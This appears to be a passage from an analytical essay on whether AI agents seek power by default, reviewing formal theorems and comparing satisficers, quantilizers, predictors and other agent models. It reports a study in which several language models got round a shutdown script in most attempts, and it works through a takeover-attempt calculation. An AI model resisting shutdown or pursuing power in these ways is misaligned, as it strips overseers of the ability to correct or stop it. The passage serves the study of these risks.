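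Thorstad's last objection is that we can learn little about what an agent will do by rearranging its utilities. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. He could commit many other crimes against her, so most rearrangements of his values would make him a criminal, but that doesn't make him likely to become one. AI systems don't get their goals at random from training, just as people don't get their values at random from their upbringing.

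He is less convincing when he uses what language models say as evidence that their goals will generalise well. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give people tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it said no and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model can explain why an action is wrong and still take it. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were much more capable than GPT-4o, and only a few of them are known to have objected.

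Another argument for power-seeking does not depend on counting goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) claims that training would reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking. A system with such a goal would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, and the high rewards it earned would strengthen the goal. The argument assumes that the system has already acquired the goal and understands its situation. It would also apply to a non-maximiser that planned far enough ahead to behave well for the sake of later opportunities.

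### Power without counting outcomes

Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) examines how much truth there is in the idea that agents seek power by default. It assumes an expected-utility maximiser and represents our ignorance of its goals by drawing its utility function at random, without favouring any outcome in advance. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems are random.

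In the simplest of Tarsney's definitions, one position gives an agent more power than another if it lets the agent bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that the other does, and others too. He proves that a random maximiser is more likely to choose the more powerful position. Survival is usually the more powerful position, because an active agent can do nothing and get roughly the same result as if it were off. This argument doesn't depend on counting outcomes, so it avoids the Dreamland problem whenever staying active really does leave the other options available.

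Most real choices involve giving something up, and no general ranking by power exists for such choices. Suppose Pac-Man faces three possible outcomes, a cherry, another fruit and death, and can have one of two devices. The first removes one outcome of his choice and makes the other two equally likely. The second gives one outcome of his choice a probability of 60% and the other two 20% each. If he values both fruits at 1 and death at 0, the first device has an expected value of 1 and the second 0.8. If he values only the cherry, the first has an expected value of 0.5 and the second 0.6. We can't predict which he will take without knowing something about his goals.

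Tarsney concludes that the prediction that agents will seek power is most useful for agents with a good chance of nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every maximiser would want that much power unless its prospects were already excellent or the attempt meant giving up a great deal. The prediction is much less informative in a world with many powerful agents, where even the strongest has limited control. In Tarsney's sense of the word, one agent's power doesn't have to reduce anyone else's. For example, if friends ordering a pizza would all go along with whatever any one of them suggested, each has complete power over the toppings.

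Modelling an AI as a maximiser rather than another kind of agent matters most when gaining power is risky or requires sacrifices. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 0.5 and could attempt a takeover that gives it 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. A maximiser attempts it, because 0.9 is more than 0.5. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.4 already has an acceptable option, so it has no reason to take the risk, although its rule permits the attempt. A quantilizer attempts it at most 1/q times as often as the people it imitates. These agents may survive as often as a maximiser in Pac-Man, where survival requires no sacrifice, and still be much less likely to fight for survival.

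### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to bring the theorem closer to real training by considering only goals that would have made the agent's behaviour in training optimal. For example, in the game CoinRun, an agent that has always found a coin at the end of the level may have learned to seek the coin or the end of the level. Both goals fit the training, but they lead to different behaviour when the coin is somewhere else.

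The proof concerns an agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or move on to other states it has never visited. Suppose the agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. Its goal gives a reward of 20 for shutting down, which it can collect only once, and 1 for each step it spends in a workshop. Staying in the workshop forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the two rewards, shutting down is worth 1 and staying in the workshop is worth 200, so the agent stays active. Neither state came up in training, so both goals fit the training equally well.

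If the agent can reach n such states and return to them often enough, every goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that don't. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals then favour staying active, which is 90% when n = 9. An agent that cares more about the distant future can collect enough reward from more of these states, so n increases.

This is a proof about a simplified agent, and Krakovna and Kramar list its assumptions. One is that rewards are never negative. If each step in the workshop had a reward of −2 and shutting down had a reward of −1, the agent would shut down. It would still shut down if the two rewards were swapped, because ten steps at −1 add up to −10, while shutting down has a reward of only −2. The proof also assumes that the agent learns a goal at all, that it can't return to any familiar state, and that training picks at random among the goals that fit. *The Veto Variable*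 (2026) points out that these assumptions replace optimal behaviour with another idealisation. It also cites Turner's own warning that trained systems don't necessarily optimise the reward they were trained on.

The random choice of goal is the hardest assumption to defend. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives the example of someone who finds a pet albino snake unattended. If goals were chosen at random, an agent that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would be just as likely to have learned a goal that favours stealing albino snakes. Real systems learn general features such as theft and apply them to new cases. They do this imperfectly, so some goals will generalise badly, but the fraction n/(n + 1) does not estimate how many.

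Krakovna and Kramar's result is best read as a warning that good behaviour in training doesn't determine what an agent will do in a very different situation. Bellot and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about agents with known goals but unknown beliefs. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) instead starts with an agent that doesn't resist shutdown and examines how fragile that behaviour is.

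### Tests of resistance to shutdown

Thorstad examines a 2026 study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told the models that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the shutdown and went on to later problems in 88% to 95% of attempts.

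Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but was still 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether when the instructions also explained that they could comply by continuing to ask for the next problem.

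If an agent has a fixed goal of its own that shutdown would frustrate, explaining the shutdown procedure shouldn't make it comply, unless it is pretending. The results look more like those of a system trying to follow instructions that conflict. They also don't fit an agent whose goal was drawn at random from those that match its training, since most such goals would give no special weight to a clear request. Thorstad adds that a request to shut down is evidence that something has gone wrong, so even a maximiser may comply if it cares about what people want.

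But these were 2025 models on a harmless task, and none of them had much to gain by staying active. The study also shows that resistance can appear without anyone training for it, as a by-product of a system working to finish its task. Developers can't count on every instruction being clear, and an agent far into a long job may meet a conflict that nobody foresaw.

Developers could also try to remove the preference for staying active. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), building on Thornley's work, trained agents in small grid worlds to have preferences only between lives of the same length. Each agent collected coins and could press a button to get more time. The agents learned to collect coins efficiently in whatever time they had, but to choose at random between a short life and a long one. Their preferences are incomplete in the sense used in the earlier discussion of money pumps, so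 they violate one of the axioms by design.

Thorstad objects to the loss of performance. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game and ten in a long one. An ordinary agent presses the button for the long game and gets ten, while the neutral agent gets 5.5 on average. The gap grows as the long game offers more coins. This is a serious drawback for an agent whose job requires staying active, such as keeping a server running. It matters less if humans decide how long the agent runs and the agent has no legitimate way to change that.

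### The seven agents compared

The theorems make one prediction about many agents at once. Comparing the seven alternatives in more detail shows where their predictions differ.

| Agent | What is limited or changed | Kind of claim | Resource-seeking | Keeping its goals | Pattern of errors | As capability grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficer or aspiration-based agent | Rule of choice | Description of people (Simon), design for AI | No need beyond the target, but not forbidden | A satisficer may turn itself into a maximiser | Passes over better options even with time to spare | Meets a fixed target more easily; Simon's threshold rises |
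| Quantilizer | Rule of choice | Design | At most 1/q times as common as in the base distribution | No special reason to keep its rule | Those of the base distribution, up to 1/q times likelier | Developers may be tempted to lower q |
| Bounded-optimal agent | Computation, time and memory | Design for AI, description of people | Wants more hardware if it is worth the effort | Much like a maximiser | Most common where thinking isn't worth the effort | Becomes more like a maximiser |
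| Self-modifying agent with small errors | Accuracy of choice or knowledge | Theoretical description of the worst case | Much like a maximiser at first | Keeps them if only its knowledge is wrong | Errors of choice can grow, errors of knowledge don't | Smaller errors postpone the worst loss |
| Limited services | Task, resources and authority | Mostly description, partly design | Stays within its budget unless breaking it pays | Has no goal beyond the task | Badly chosen scores, and services that combine into agents | Services improve, and agents become easier to build |
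| Predictor that plays characters | No goal of its own | Description, with Scientist AI as a design | Depends on the character | Goals may change with the scene | Those of the likeliest author or character | Characters become more realistic; more reinforcement learning may add goals |
| Incoherent agent | Consistency | Description | Attempts that it doesn't sustain | Goals conflict or drift | Varies between attempts | Less coherent, according to the hypothesis |

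Resources are still useful to all of the alternative agents. A service could often raise its score with a faster computer, and a character with a goal could use money. Thorstad's first claim, that power would help with many goals, therefore holds for nearly all of these agents. His second claim, that the agent will pursue power, holds less widely because it depends on the rule the agent follows, what it is allowed to do and how well it can keep to a plan.

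Satisficers, quantilizers, limited services and predictors share a weakness, because their limits apply only to their own choices. Any of them can build or become part of a system without those limits, so predictions about them have to cover that system too.

The models differ most in their predictions about the effect of greater capability. Bounded-optimal agents and Simon's satisficers become more like maximisers as they become more capable, but a quantilizer does so only if its developers lower q. The hot mess hypothesis predicts that more capable agents will be less like maximisers. A self-modifying agent might change in either direction, since it could start out almost perfect and still install a successor that does everything wrong.

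The models also make different predictions about what will reduce an agent's mistakes. More time to think should remove many of a bounded-optimal agent's errors but make no difference to a satisficer that has already found an acceptable option. Averaging several answers should reduce an incoherent agent's errors if they are random, but it won't help a predictor that has inferred the wrong author, since the predictor will make much the same mistake every time.

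Researchers could tell some of these agents apart by running the earlier simulated test 1,000 times, each time offering the guardian of the house control of the fire brigade. A maximiser would accept every time. A satisficer that considers its ordinary precautions first would never accept, and a quantilizer would almost never accept if human guards hardly ever would. An incoherent agent would accept in some runs and not in others, for no identifiable reason.

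Changing the test conditions would distinguish more of these agents. With more time, a bounded-optimal agent starts to accept. A predictor changes its answer if the prompt describes a ruthless guard instead of a conscientious one. A limited service may be unable to accept, in which case the test is whether it looks for a way to. A self-modifying agent may behave perfectly throughout the test because its worst errors come later. Today's coding agents could show several of these patterns at once, since they are predictors trained on outcomes and run with limited time.
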